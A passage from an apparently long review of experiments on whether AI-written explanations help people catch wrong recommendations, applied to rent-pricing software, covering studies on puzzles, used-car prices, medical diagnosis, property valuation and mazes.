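The messages in that puzzle experiment were short, but a language model can write a full justification for every flat. On the rent screen, it might write, "Demand is strong at this time of year and the building is nearly full, which supports a rent of $2,140."

The driver display gives much the same reasons, but its lines have to add up to the recommended rent. If a software fault raised the rent to $2,340, the display would have to show the extra $200 somewhere, and the manager might notice it. The written explanation would read just as well with $2,340 in it. It also leaves out the floor, which lowered the rent, and presents a pattern in the model's data as a fact about demand.

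### How closely the text follows the calculation

Some software first calculates how much each factor contributed to the rent, then has a language model put those contributions into sentences, so the vendor can check each sentence against the calculation. But a language model can also write an explanation from only the facts about the flat and the finished rent. It will then produce reasons that fit $2,140, whether or not they affected the calculation. Even when the language model sets the price itself, its reasons are also generated text and may not describe how it reached the number.

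A written explanation is faithful if its reasons are the ones that produced the recommendation. Developers can test this by changing a factor and running the pricing model again. If the explanation lists the season as a reason but the model recommends $2,140 for every month, the explanation is unfaithful.

Silva (2025) tested language models' explanations of their own recommendations, outside pricing, against a measure of which features mattered, and the explanations often didn't match it. Readers may not be able to tell, since they didn't consistently find explanations based on their own preferences more effective or persuasive than generic ones.

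A faithful written explanation can still accompany a wrong recommendation because, like the driver display, it leaves out the roadworks. Experiments with people are therefore needed to show whether written explanations help them catch a bad price.

### Visual puzzles

*The Persuasion Paradox* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with university students. Two used puzzles that show a grid of shapes with one panel missing and eight candidates to fill it.

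In the first, 27 students answered alone, then saw an AI's answer, and then saw either a written explanation or a heatmap of the parts of the image that had influenced the AI. They could change their answer at each step.

| | Correct | Confidence, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer made students more accurate. The explanation made them more confident (p = 0.01) but not more accurate. When the AI was wrong, students were right about 34% of the time both before and after they saw the explanation. These figures combine both kinds of explanation, so they don't isolate the effect of the written ones.

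Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues found in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025) that people overestimated the accuracy of language models' answers when they came with the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. People judged accuracy better when the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect how sure the model was. A vendor that adds a second paragraph to the explanation of each recommended rent could therefore make managers more confident without giving them anything new to check.

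The second puzzle experiment compared different kinds of help. Cohen's team split 100 students into five groups of 20 and gave each student ten hard puzzles. Students with no AI solved 24.6%. The other four groups saw an AI's answer, which was right on six puzzles and wrong on four. One of these groups saw nothing else and solved 53.5%, and a group with heatmaps solved 55.0%. These are the results for the remaining two:

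| Shown with the AI's answer | Accepted its right answers | Corrected its wrong answers | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Probability of each option | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |

The AI gave four wrong answers to each of the 20 students in each group, or 80 per group. Students who read explanations corrected 13 of them, and students who saw probabilities corrected 30.

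The paper's first version concluded that written explanations make people much less able to recover from an AI's errors. It reported a significant difference between the groups (p < 0.001), but it gave the same test statistic for error correction as for overall accuracy, which looks like a mix-up.

The researchers posted a revision on 18 August 2026, according to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026). They retitled the paper *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in Human-AI Collaboration* and removed the word "persuasion" from the text. The percentages stayed the same, but the difference in error correction across the four kinds of AI help now narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055). In the new abstract, the researchers conclude that no single kind of support works everywhere.

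A p-value of 0.055 doesn't show that the difference is zero, and the test covered all four groups at once instead of comparing explanations with probabilities directly. The design is a bigger problem, because one group's errors may have been easier to spot. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model, supplied the answers for the group with written explanations, while a network trained on this type of puzzle supplied the answers and probabilities for the other group. The researchers chose the puzzles separately for each group to get six right answers and four wrong ones from each model.

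The task was also harder than rejecting a bad price. A student who rightly rejected the AI's answer but then picked another wrong panel counted as having failed to correct it, whereas a leasing manager who doubts a recommended rent of $2,140 only has to find a better one. The probabilities may have helped students pick a second choice, since the network often spread them over several options.

### Law-school questions

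The third experiment used logic questions from the American law-school admission test, and written explanations worked best. Again the AI was right on six out of ten questions, and each group had 20 students. ChatGPT-5, a language model, supplied the answers, the probabilities and one set of explanations, and test-preparation experts supplied another set.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Accepted its right answers | Corrected its wrong answers | Correct overall |
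|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Experts' explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Students who read the language model's explanations accepted more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones. If they had only become more willing to accept its answers, they would not have corrected more of the wrong ones, so they seem to have become better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The groups differed significantly in overall accuracy (p < 0.001). The evidence for error correction is less certain because the paper repeats the test statistic it reported for accuracy.

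Cohen and colleagues suggest that verbal explanations suit verbal problems. A student can check the argument in an explanation directly against the passage, but has to turn a sentence about rotating shapes back into a picture before checking it.

The researchers also gave the two language models different instructions, asking for the logic behind the best choice on the puzzles but a sentence or two on each of the four options on the law-school questions. So when ChatGPT-5 picked the wrong option, its text could still contain a decent argument for the right one. The experiments didn't separate the effect of the instructions from that of the other differences between the experiments, but a pricing vendor could try something similar by having the software give reasons for $2,060 as well as for $2,140.

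The probabilities did badly on these questions because ChatGPT-5 often assigned very high probabilities to wrong answers. These figures were uncalibrated and came from asking the model how confident it was. If a pricing assistant writes that it is "95% sure" of a rent, that number may be no more reliable than the rest of its text.

### Screening new ventures

Both of those tasks have one correct answer. Judging which new ventures deserve support is closer to pricing, because nobody knows the right decision at the time and many ideas are never tried.

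*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment in which 228 people screened 48 real entries to a competition run by MIT Solve, which supports ventures with a social purpose. The screeners, who were 72 experts and 156 members of the MIT Solve community according to a UMass seminar notice, made 3,002 decisions. Some worked alone, some saw a recommendation from the language model GPT-4 to pass or reject each entry, and some also saw GPT-4's written reasons.

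Charles Ayoubi, one of the researchers, presented the current results in November 2026, and the abstract is in TECHNIS's *Current Seminar*. Recommendations without written reasons improved screeners' decisions, measured against the judgments of an independent expert panel. Adding written reasons made screeners comply more but did not improve their decisions. They complied more mostly when the recommendation was to reject, so they turned down substantially more entries that the panel would have let through.

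Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a consultancy's summary of the study, reports that screeners who saw GPT-4's recommendations agreed with them about 75% of the time, with or without its reasons. Screeners who hadn't seen the recommendations agreed with them 54% of the time. The group that read the reasons made one serious mistake more often than the group that saw only the recommendations, a harm that an overall agreement rate would barely show.

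The 2025 version of the study reported more favorable results for explanations. Both groups with AI help did better than people working alone, though adding written reasons still did not improve the quality of decisions. People also followed GPT-4 more when its text was persuasive and when its judgments on the different criteria agreed. In a rent recommendation, the equivalent would be demand, occupancy and comparables all supporting the same conclusion, which would reassure readers even if none of the three accounted for the roadworks.

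It is hard to learn from wrongly rejecting a recommendation or from setting a rent too low. If the software recommends $1,950 for a flat that would have let at $2,140, and supplies a sensible paragraph about a weak market, the flat lets within days and the recommendation looks like a success. No pricing study has tested whether written reasons are especially persuasive when they support a price cut.

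The researchers attribute the harm to people reading GPT-4's reasons instead of checking the entry themselves. Eye-tracking evidence from another workplace fits this. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) found that when advice on a shift plan came with explanations, people looked more at the explanation and less at the plan. They liked having explanations, but they accepted about as much advice as they did without them and were no more confident in their decisions.

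### Used-car prices

The most relevant test for pricing is *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), which asked 240 people to judge whether the asking prices of used cars in German online listings were reasonable or too high. All had bought or evaluated used cars, but none were professional dealers or appraisers. Each saw photographs, specifications and a verdict from the language model GPT-5.1 for 16 cars. Three car experts had set the correct answers, and GPT-5.1's verdicts matched them for 12 of the 16 cars.

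Half of the participants also read GPT-5.1's explanation, which raised their rate of right decisions by 2.9 percentage points (p = 0.025, one-sided). The gain came from right verdicts, which participants accepted 74.6% of the time with explanations and 69.9% without. They rejected wrong verdicts 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

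These rates give a d′ of about 0.35 with explanations and 0.27 without, a difference that is also within the noise. In both cases, people could barely tell correct verdicts from incorrect ones. They would have been right 75% of the time if they had accepted every verdict, but no group reached 67%. Under these conditions, almost anything that makes people more willing to accept verdicts will improve their score.

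Adding explanations wouldn't necessarily make a firm more money. Suppose that, as in the example of the 1,000 recommendations, rejecting a sound one costs $10 and accepting a wrong one costs $60. Taking the car results at face value, explanations would prevent about 35 unnecessary rejections per 1,000 recommendations, saving $350. But they would also lead people to accept about six more wrong ones, which would cost about as much as the firm saved.

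Mishra and colleagues also showed half of the participants what GPT-5.1 concluded from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone, in addition to its overall verdict. The researchers chose the cars so that the overall verdict was right 75% of the time whether or not the two separate conclusions agreed.

When the two assessments agreed, showing them raised acceptance of right verdicts from 70.8% to 80.0% but lowered the share of wrong verdicts people caught from 37.5% to 25.0%. When the assessments disagreed, showing them had almost no effect. People treated agreement as confirmation, although both assessments came from the same language model and could share its mistakes. A pricing assistant could create the same impression of independent support by writing that "both market conditions and the features of the flat" support a rent, when one model has processed both.

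### A "why this price?" assistant

A leasing manager can check some written reasons much more easily than others. If the reason given is that Flat B let for $2,230, she can look at Flat B. A hotelier can just as easily open the settings to check RoomPriceGenie's note that an old price cap is holding a price down. But if the reason is "demand is strong", the manager has little on the screen to check it against. The law-school results are therefore most likely to carry over when the manager has the evidence in front of her, as those students did.

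The used-car experiment is the better guide to how a general explanation would affect staff. Going by its results, they would probably accept somewhat more recommendations without getting better at spotting the wrong ones.

It is less clear how written reasons would affect experienced pricing staff. MIT Solve reports that AI help benefited novice screeners most, but that finding covers AI help in general, not the explanations alone. The car buyers had all their information on the screen, so they had no information from elsewhere, such as the roadworks, to weigh against the text. They also made a yes-or-no judgment instead of setting a price.

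None of these experiments compared a driver display with a written version of the same contributions either. That would be the most useful test for vendors who already calculate the contributions, because it would separate the effect of putting the reasons in writing from the effect of the reasons themselves.

GPT-4, which wrote the screening reasons, dates from 2023. Newer models make fewer mistakes on many tasks and write more convincingly, so staff may see fewer wrong recommendations but find them harder to spot.

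Unlike a fixed paragraph, an assistant could answer the manager's questions, such as whether $2,140 allows for the roadworks. The right answer is that the pricing model has no data on them, and she would learn more from that than from any of the reasons on the screen. But a language model that has only the flat's details and the recommended rent might reply that the rent reflects "current local conditions".

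Vendors could test their software's explanations before any staff see them. They could ask about facts they know the model lacks, and they could change a rent of $2,140 to $2,340 and request a new explanation. If the explanations for both rents are equally convincing, they are not evidence for either.

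## How explanations make accepting a recommendation easier

A written explanation may lead a leasing manager to accept a recommended rent without weighing the reasons given, even when they are no evidence for that rent. She may take the presence of an explanation as a sign that the software is good at pricing. The rent may then start to feel like the software's decision, so that she seems less to blame if the flat stands empty. She may also see little point in phoning a colleague to ask about the local market if she believes a competent system has set the price.

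A display of the factors behind a recommended price could have the same effect. But explanations can also make a recommendation harder to accept, for example when the software cites "high occupancy" in a building that is a third empty. Experiments differ on whether explanations make acceptance easier overall.

### Trust and responsibility in a car-price experiment

Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, tested whether trust and a shift of responsibility lead people to accept wrong advice. In an online study, 200 people judged whether each of twelve cars was worth more or less than $15,000. They gave an answer, saw an AI's answer and could then change their own. About half of them also saw SHAP contributions for each car. Participants weren't told the right answers during the task.

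The model was right about 98% of the cars in its own tests, so the researchers altered some of its input data until it was right about only half of the cars in the experiment. At that accuracy it was no better than a coin toss, and participants had nothing to gain from following it. On average, each participant gave up 1.0 correct answers for a wrong verdict, which is overreliance in the strict sense, and corrected 0.6 wrong answers.

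After the twelve cars, participants rated how transparent the AI was, how competent it was and how far the outcome was its responsibility. Matschak and colleagues then fitted a mediation model, which estimates how much of the link between two things runs through others. Each path has a coefficient, the change in one measure, in standard deviations, that goes with a rise of one standard deviation in the measure before it. Multiplying the coefficients along a path gives its total strength:

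| Path from perceived transparency to wrong acceptances | Calculation | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | | −0.255 |
| Through trust in the AI's competence | 0.796 × 0.265 | +0.211 |
| Through responsibility placed on the AI | 0.664 × 0.327 | +0.217 |
| All paths together | | +0.173 |

Among people who trusted the AI equally and held it equally responsible, those who found it more transparent accepted fewer wrong verdicts, which is the benefit designers hope for. But people who found it more transparent also tended to trust it more and hold it more responsible, and both were associated with accepting more wrong verdicts. Together, these two associations outweighed the benefit, so people who found the AI more transparent tended to accept more wrong verdicts overall.

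Perceived transparency was also associated with more corrections of wrong answers (+0.174 in total), although neither trust nor responsibility significantly explained the association. People who found the AI transparent seem to have followed it more often in general.

### How much of this came from the explanations?

The paths all start from how transparent the AI seemed, not from whether it gave explanations. The researchers assigned explanations at random, so the best test of what explanations caused is to compare people who received them with people who didn't. The correlation between having explanations and accepting wrong verdicts was only 0.105, or about 0.3 extra wrong acceptances per person over the twelve cars. With 200 people, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong about one time in seven.

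The mediation model implies an even smaller effect. Explanations raised perceived transparency by a coefficient of 0.192, and multiplying this by 0.173 gives 0.033, or roughly one extra wrong acceptance for every eleven people who saw explanations. Explanations also correlated only weakly with trust (0.097) and responsibility (0.100).

The evidence that trust and responsibility led participants to follow the AI therefore rests on ratings they gave after finishing the task, and following the AI could instead have influenced those ratings. One of the items was "I believe that the task outcome is the responsibility (contribution) of the AI". Participants who had changed several answers to match the AI's could agree with that simply because it was true. Those who had often followed the AI might also rate it as competent to make sense of what they had done.

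The evidence for the helpful direct path, from perceived transparency to fewer wrong acceptances, is also weak. On its own, perceived transparency was correlated with slightly more wrong acceptances (0.139). The relationship became negative only when the model held trust and responsibility constant, and even then it was barely significant (p = 0.045). Transparency and trust were closely correlated (0.774), so few participants can have rated the AI high on one and low on the other, and the estimate depends heavily on those few.

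So the experiment provides a plausible account of how reasons might lead people to accept a recommendation, but only weak evidence that they did. The stakes were also low, and a leasing manager who has to explain an empty flat to its owner may be less inclined to feel that the software is responsible.

### Medical students and an AI that was usually right

A larger experiment outside pricing gives stronger evidence that explanations themselves make people follow advice. In *AI Transparency Paradox*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues had 257 medical students in China make 15 diagnoses each. For every case, students divided 100 percentage points among five possible diagnoses, saw advice from ChatGPT-4o and divided the points again. They earned more for putting more points on the right diagnosis. Some students, chosen at random, saw only the AI's answer, while others also saw its clinical reasons,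 such as the patient's symptoms and test results. The AI was right in about 73% of cases.

Explanations made both good and bad advice more persuasive. According to the abstract, they raised the share of points on the right diagnosis by 4.3 when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.6 when the AI was wrong. The main table gives larger figures, a gain of 6.3 and a loss of 4.9.

The effect was largest where the student and the AI disagreed. This is how many points students put on the right diagnosis:

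| | Before the advice | After the answer only | After the answer and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student right at first, AI wrong | 79.9 | 35.7 | 21.3 |
| Student wrong at first, AI right | 8.4 | 74.6 | 88.4 |

In the first row, showing the answer alone lowered diagnostic accuracy by about 44 points, and adding reasons lowered it by another 14. In the second row, adding reasons raised accuracy by about 14 points.

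Explanations raised overall accuracy by about 3 points because the AI was usually right. That average gives equal weight to points lost and points gained. Based on the figures in the main table, explanations would do net harm if a point lost on the AI's errors mattered more than about three and a half times as much as a point gained on its correct answers. In the earlier example of 1,000 recommendations, accepting a wrong one cost six times as much as overriding a sound one.

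### Acting as if the AI were better than it is

Khanna and colleagues also worked out how accurate the students seemed to think the AI was. Suppose a student gives a diagnosis a probability of p, and the AI then names that diagnosis. If the AI is right with probability μ and spreads its errors evenly over the other four options, Bayes' rule gives the new probability as

new probability = p × μ ÷ [p × μ + (1 − p) × (1 − μ) ÷ 4]

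A student with no idea gives each diagnosis 20%. With μ at 73%, she should raise the one that the AI names to 73%. If she raises it to 88% instead, she is acting as if the AI were right 88% of the time. The researchers ran the formula backwards in this way to find the accuracy that each student's change of mind implied. These are the averages:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 83.9% | 75.8% |
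| Answer and reasons | 88.2% | 79.2% |

When students saw explanations, they treated the AI as about 15 points more accurate than it was when it was right, and about 6 points more accurate when it was wrong. Most of the 15-point gap was there without explanations, which added only 4.3 points when the AI was right and 3.4 when it was wrong. Because these increases are so similar, explanations seem to have made students more willing to accept advice but little better at telling good advice from bad.

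The benchmark rests on the strong assumptions that the AI is equally reliable on every case and that students know its true accuracy. Under the first assumption, a student who correctly recognised an easy case and followed the AI closely would count as relying on it too much. The same assumptions apply to both groups, so the increase from adding reasons is more trustworthy than the gap from 73%.

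Explanations also made students more certain of their final diagnoses, whether the AI was right or wrong. A manager who feels certain that a rent is right is less likely to ask anyone else about it.

Explanations may also weaken the effect of a confidence display. The AI showed some students a single diagnosis and others probabilities for several. When the AI was wrong and gave no reasons, students who saw probabilities kept 18.2 points on the right diagnosis, compared with 10.4 for those who saw a single answer. With reasons, the figures were 11.6 and 7.3, so the advantage of showing probabilities fell by nearly half. This evidence is weaker, because the drop among students who saw probabilities was only marginally significant (p < 0.1). Still, if a vendor puts a persuasive paragraph beside a wide price range, staff might pay less attention to the range.

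Knowing more did not protect students when the AI was wrong. The quarter of students whose first answers were most accurate gained 4.2 points from explanations when the AI was right, but they also had more correct answers to give up, and they lost 10.0 points when it was wrong. With an AI that is right 73% of the time, those effects almost cancel out.

### Estate agents who hand over the valuation

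If explanations make software seem competent, people may stop reviewing individual recommendations and let the software set the price. In *Please take over*, Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023) studied real-estate agents who could value flats themselves or delegate the task to an AI. Agents delegated more often when they received an explanation of how the AI worked. Delegating is closer to turning on automatic acceptance than to approving a price on the screen.

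Agents who knew the market well were generally more inclined to delegate when they had explanations, and they put in less effort. Agents who knew less responded this way only when the explanations matched what they already believed about how a flat's features affect its price.

A less knowledgeable agent probably reacts like that because a match between her beliefs and the AI's explanation makes both look right. For example, she may already think that a balcony adds a lot to the price, and the explanation may show the same. The match is poor evidence, since she and the model may share a mistake. The pattern resembles the confirmation bias that the same three researchers found among German property professionals.

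The behaviour of the knowledgeable agents is more worrying for a firm that keeps people in charge of prices for their expertise. Bauer and colleagues warn that explanations may transfer control from people to AI "under the veil of transparency". If a firm adds explanations to help its staff supervise the software, its most experienced staff could end up supervising it less.

### When handing over is the right decision

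Delegating more pricing decisions to a model is harmful only if the person would have set better prices. Delegation is sensible when the model is more accurate and the person has no information that the model lacks. Explanations should therefore be judged by whether they help people decide which prices to delegate.

Von Zahn, Liebich and colleagues (2025) found that explanations can make accepting a recommendation easier. In *Knowing (Not) to Know*, 149 German estate agents predicted the listing prices of four flats. For each flat, they chose whether their own prediction or an AI's would count before they saw the AI's price. Half of the agents first saw plots of how the AI's predictions changed with each feature, such as living space or year of construction. The plots described the model in general, and no agent saw an explanation of the AI's prediction for any of the four flats.

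A prediction counted as accurate if it was within 10% of the listing price. These were the averages for flats whose details the agents saw before choosing:

| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of their own predictions that agents expected to be accurate | 54.2% | 43.7% |
| Share that were accurate | 10.8% | 14.4% |
| Flats delegated to the AI | 41% | 54% |
| Agents' error on flats they kept | €477,712 | €289,856 |
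| AI's error on flats they delegated | €130,366 | €91,992 |
| Error on all flats together | €335,426 | €183,929 |

Agents were badly overconfident, and explanations lowered their confidence. Explanations did not significantly improve the agents' pricing of flats or raise their expectations of the AI. The agents delegated more because they had become less sure of themselves, whereas in the car-price experiment, the AI's apparent competence was supposed to increase reliance.

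With explanations, agents seem to have chosen better which flats to delegate, as well as delegating more of them. If they had only delegated more, with the same average errors on the flats they kept and the flats they handed over, the overall error would have fallen to only about €290,000. It fell much further. To check this, the researchers had agents make one of their four choices without seeing any details of the flat. Explanations didn't change the errors on those flats, which suggests that agents hadn't simply learned to price better.

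Without explanations, agents' errors were about €139,000 larger on flats they kept after reading the details than on flats they kept without reading them (p < 0.1). With explanations, their errors were about €35,000 smaller on the flats whose details they had read. So explanations may have helped mainly because agents stopped keeping flats they were especially bad at pricing. However, averages this large probably reflect a few very large errors, and the exact amounts are uncertain because each agent had only four flats.

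Agents who saw explanations rated their trust in the AI 0.93 points higher on a seven-point scale, and this accounted for about 31% of the increase in delegation. In signal-detection terms, the added trust moved the threshold for delegating a flat, but it explained none of the improvement in which flats agents delegated. Agents' better knowledge of their own limits helped them choose, and it accounted for about 38% of the improvement on the flats they kept.

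The AI alone would still have been more accurate than the agents, with an average error of €113,524. Always choosing the closer of the AI's and the agent's estimates would have reduced the average error to €92,450, so agents could have improved on the AI's estimates for some flats.

### Learning one's limits from a disagreement

A second experiment in the same work examined the loss of confidence more closely. The researchers asked finance and insurance workers to predict whether borrowers would repay loans, and analysed responses from the 152 who had paid attention. Explanations again increased delegation, from 53.5% to 59.1% of loans, and raised the share of correct predictions from 63.2% to 66.0%.

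This time participants rated their confidence in each prediction. On loans that people found hard, which an earlier group had judged correctly only 46.2% of the time, explanations lowered average confidence from 67.5% to 61.0%. On easier loans, which the earlier group had judged correctly 80.5% of the time, confidence fell from 69.8% to 66.2%. Participants became better at telling hard loans from easier ones, but they also became less confident about loans they were good at judging.

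Confidence fell mainly among people who thought the AI's approach differed from their own, and hardly changed among those who saw a close match. This makes sense if people were discovering their limits, since someone who learns that an accurate model gives a lot of weight to a feature she ignored has good reason to doubt her own judgment.

This finding is hard to reconcile with *Please take over*, in which less knowledgeable agents delegated more only when the explanations agreed with them. The results may differ because people can delegate either when agreement makes them trust the AI or when disagreement makes them doubt themselves. The two works share three authors and describe similar tasks with estate agents, so they may not be fully independent evidence.

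The reply that delegation can be right is convincing for flats like those in the experiment, because the agents and the AI saw the same eight features and the AI was far more accurate. Unlike those agents, a leasing manager who knows about the roadworks has information the model lacks. If the plots make her less sure of herself in general, she might accept the model's price for the flat beside the roadworks too, even though her doubts are justified only for ordinary flats.

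### Explanations that staff liked but did not follow

People can also welcome explanations without accepting more advice. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, the eye-tracking study of shift planning, 16 staff at a German hospital each went through six suggested changes without explanations and six with them. Twelve of the staff drew up shift plans as part of their job. On average, participants accepted 4.44 changes without explanations and 4.50 with them.

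In interviews, however, eleven of the 16 said the explanations were useful, and five said the explanations made them more willing to act on the advice. Based on the interviews alone, the hospital might have expected acceptance to rise.

The explanations were only a few words long, such as "reduction of overstaffing", and may have added little to what an experienced planner could already see. Three participants didn't notice them. The study also had too few participants to detect anything but a large effect on acceptance, so it is weak evidence that explanations had no effect.

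Its eye-tracking results are relevant to the idea that reasons make checking seem less necessary. With explanations, the typical share of viewing time spent on the shift plan fell from 71% to 64%, while the share spent on the advice rose from 19% to 24%. The researchers conclude that explanations replaced independent checking. But the total time spent looking at the plan did not reliably change, so the planners may have read the explanations in addition to checking as before. The suggestions also had no recorded right or wrong answers, so nobody can tell whether the planners missed anything.

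### Explanations that make people object

Some explanations make people less willing to accept a recommendation. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants made loan decisions using an AI's predictions of who would default. When explanations showed that the AI marked down borrowers who were female or not white, participants overrode its recommendation more often, even though it was the most profitable option.

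This complicates the idea that explanations shift responsibility to the software. Someone who has read an objectionable reason for a prediction has to decide whether to act on it, a decision that people who see only the prediction don't face. Participants seem to have understood this. When their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions but avoided the explanations. They avoided the explanations less when these were presented as purely financial or left out the borrowers' demographics. A landlord's staff might likewise prefer not to know why the software recommends a higher rent in one district than in another.

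An explanation of a recommended rent rarely contains anything objectionable. "High occupancy, +$90" gives a manager no moral reason to refuse the recommendation, and no practical reason if the building really is full. Reasons like that are the most likely to reassure her because they are true and give her nothing to argue with.

Chan also found that people undervalued explanations that would have helped them. In a second experiment, the explanations complemented participants' private information and improved their decisions, but participants failed to work out in advance how useful the combination would be. The manager who knows about the roadworks could make the same mistake and not check which factors the model has taken into account.

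## What lets staff catch a wrong recommendation

A manager is more likely to find out what the model has taken into account if it takes little effort. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that accepting wrong advice is often a strategic choice, though people may not be aware of making it. They weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they would gain by getting it right. If checking an explanation takes as much effort as doing the whole task themselves, many people will accept the answer unchecked.

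### What a check is worth

For a leasing manager, the gain from checking one recommended rent is roughly

gain = chance that the rent is wrong × share of errors the check reveals × loss avoided

Suppose that 20% of recommended rents are wrong, that accepting a wrong one costs the firm $60, and that a check reveals half of the errors. Each check then saves the firm an average of 0.2 × 0.5 × $60, or $6. If the manager's time costs $30 an hour, the firm should want her to check any rent that she can check in less than 12 minutes. But with forty flats to price in a four-hour morning, she has only six minutes for each. She also has less to gain from checking than the firm does, because the firm bears the $60 loss.

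A display can make checking a recommendation more worthwhile by making it faster or by helping staff catch more errors. A display of the factors driving a recommendation is quick to read but shows nothing about the roadworks.

### Five experiments with mazes

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account on 731 people in five experiments, the maze studies that the Stanford HAI article described. Each maze had four possible exits, and participants had to find the one they could reach from the start. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people were on their own. Some participants also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could see the mistake.

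| Change | Overreliance | Estimated reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted path added, small maze | No clear change | 0.16 (−1.68 to 2.17) |
| Highlighted path added, medium maze | No clear change | 0.92 (−0.31 to 2.08) |
| Highlighted path added, large maze | Lower | 1.74 (0.89 to 2.76) |
| Highlighted path instead of written directions, large maze | Lower | 1.63 (0.69 to 2.57) |
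| Bonus of 50 cents per maze instead of 1 cent | Lower | 0.93 (0.41 to 1.46) |

The estimates are coefficients from a statistical model, not percentage points, so they show the direction of each effect better than its size.

In small mazes, highlighting the path to explain the AI's answer saved people little effort because the mazes were already easy. In large mazes, following the highlighted path was much easier than searching for the exit, and people caught more of the AI's errors. Written directions such as "left, up, right" contained the same information, but people who read them accepted about as many wrong answers as people who had no explanation. Vendors could lose the same benefit by turning a short list of figures into a paragraph.

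The effect of the bonus suggests that staff would also check more if they had more to gain from a good price. In the last experiment, people gave up more pay for highlighted paths in medium mazes than in small ones, and more for highlighted paths than for written directions, so they seem to have valued explanations that saved them work.

One exploratory test made errors obvious by turning the path blue after it crossed a wall. The 15 people who saw this version accepted no wrong answers. Pricing software could rarely do the same, because if it can detect an error, it can usually correct the price instead.

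### Whether an explanation can settle the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify the answer. Showing how the AI reached its answer isn't enough, because a model can recommend a bad price for sensible reasons.

Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier studies by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. In all five cases where it did, people working with the AI did better than either did alone. In 21 of the other 24, including the New York flat experiments, they did not. In the remaining three they did, but they did just as well when they saw only the AI's answers and confidence scores. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld did the sorting themselves, and it is easier to find a pattern in results that are already known.

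Fok and Weld also describe a variation on the maze that resembles pricing more closely, in which three exits are reachable and the task is to find the nearest one. A path to the recommended exit doesn't show that the others are further away. Fok and Weld predict that people would need to see the shortest path to each exit. Similarly, a rent of $2,140 is a good choice only if it earns more than $2,060 or $2,220 would, so staff can't verify it from reasons for $2,140 alone.

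### Factory defects and chest X-rays

The strongest evidence that explanations can help experienced staff comes from visual inspection. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024), Siemens factory workers looked for defects in pictures of electronic products, comparing each with a picture of a faultless product. Each worker judged 200 pictures, and together they made 9,600 judgments. All workers saw an AI's quality score, and some, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap showing where the AI had detected possible defects.

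In a second experiment, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays each, with the same two kinds of help.

| | Workers, score only | Workers, score and heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was right | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Overruled the AI when it was wrong | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |
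| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of people's accuracy on cases with a defect or lesion and on cases without one.

Heatmaps led the factory workers to follow more of the AI's right answers and overrule more of its wrong ones. The workers still took about five seconds per picture.

The radiologists also became more accurate overall, but they overruled fewer of the AI's wrong answers. Their d′ rose only from about 0.79 to 0.94, while their threshold fell from about −0.20 to −0.45. The heatmaps seem to have mainly made them more willing to accept the AI's answers.

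A factory worker can tell whether a part is missing just by comparing the marked spot with a picture of the faultless product. A lesion on an X-ray can be harder to make out, which may be why the radiologists' judgment improved less.

A property manager can't tell from the screen whether a recommended rent of $2,140 is right. That depends on who looks for a flat next month, and even then the manager won't find out what a rent of $2,060 would have earned.

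Luck also makes the outcome a poor test of a manager's decision. Fok and Weld give the example of two identical loan applications, where one borrower repays and the other defaults. It makes little sense to say the lender should have followed the AI's advice on one and ignored the same advice on the other. They propose judging reliance by whether the AI could be expected to do better than the person when the decision was made. By that standard, a manager who accepts a recommended rent of $2,140 for each of two identical flats is equally right about both, even if one stands empty for a month.

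Staff can verify some of the inputs to a recommended price, such as the occupancy figure or the floor the flat is on. Linking each line in the display of price factors to its underlying record would make these checks quick. They would catch incorrect data, but not a bad forecast made from correct data.

### Tedious checks and close calls

The maze experiments suggest that explanations help most with hard tasks. *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024) found nearly the opposite. Its 200 participants had to work out someone's profession from a short biography with an AI's help. Some also saw highlights on the words that had influenced the AI.

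The researchers measured how hard each biography was by how much people disagreed about it without the AI. On the easiest biographies, people who saw highlights accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers. This benefit shrank as the biographies became harder, and on the hardest ones it disappeared and may have reversed. Even on easy biographies, people who saw a wrong answer from the AI, with or without highlights, did worse than people who had no AI.

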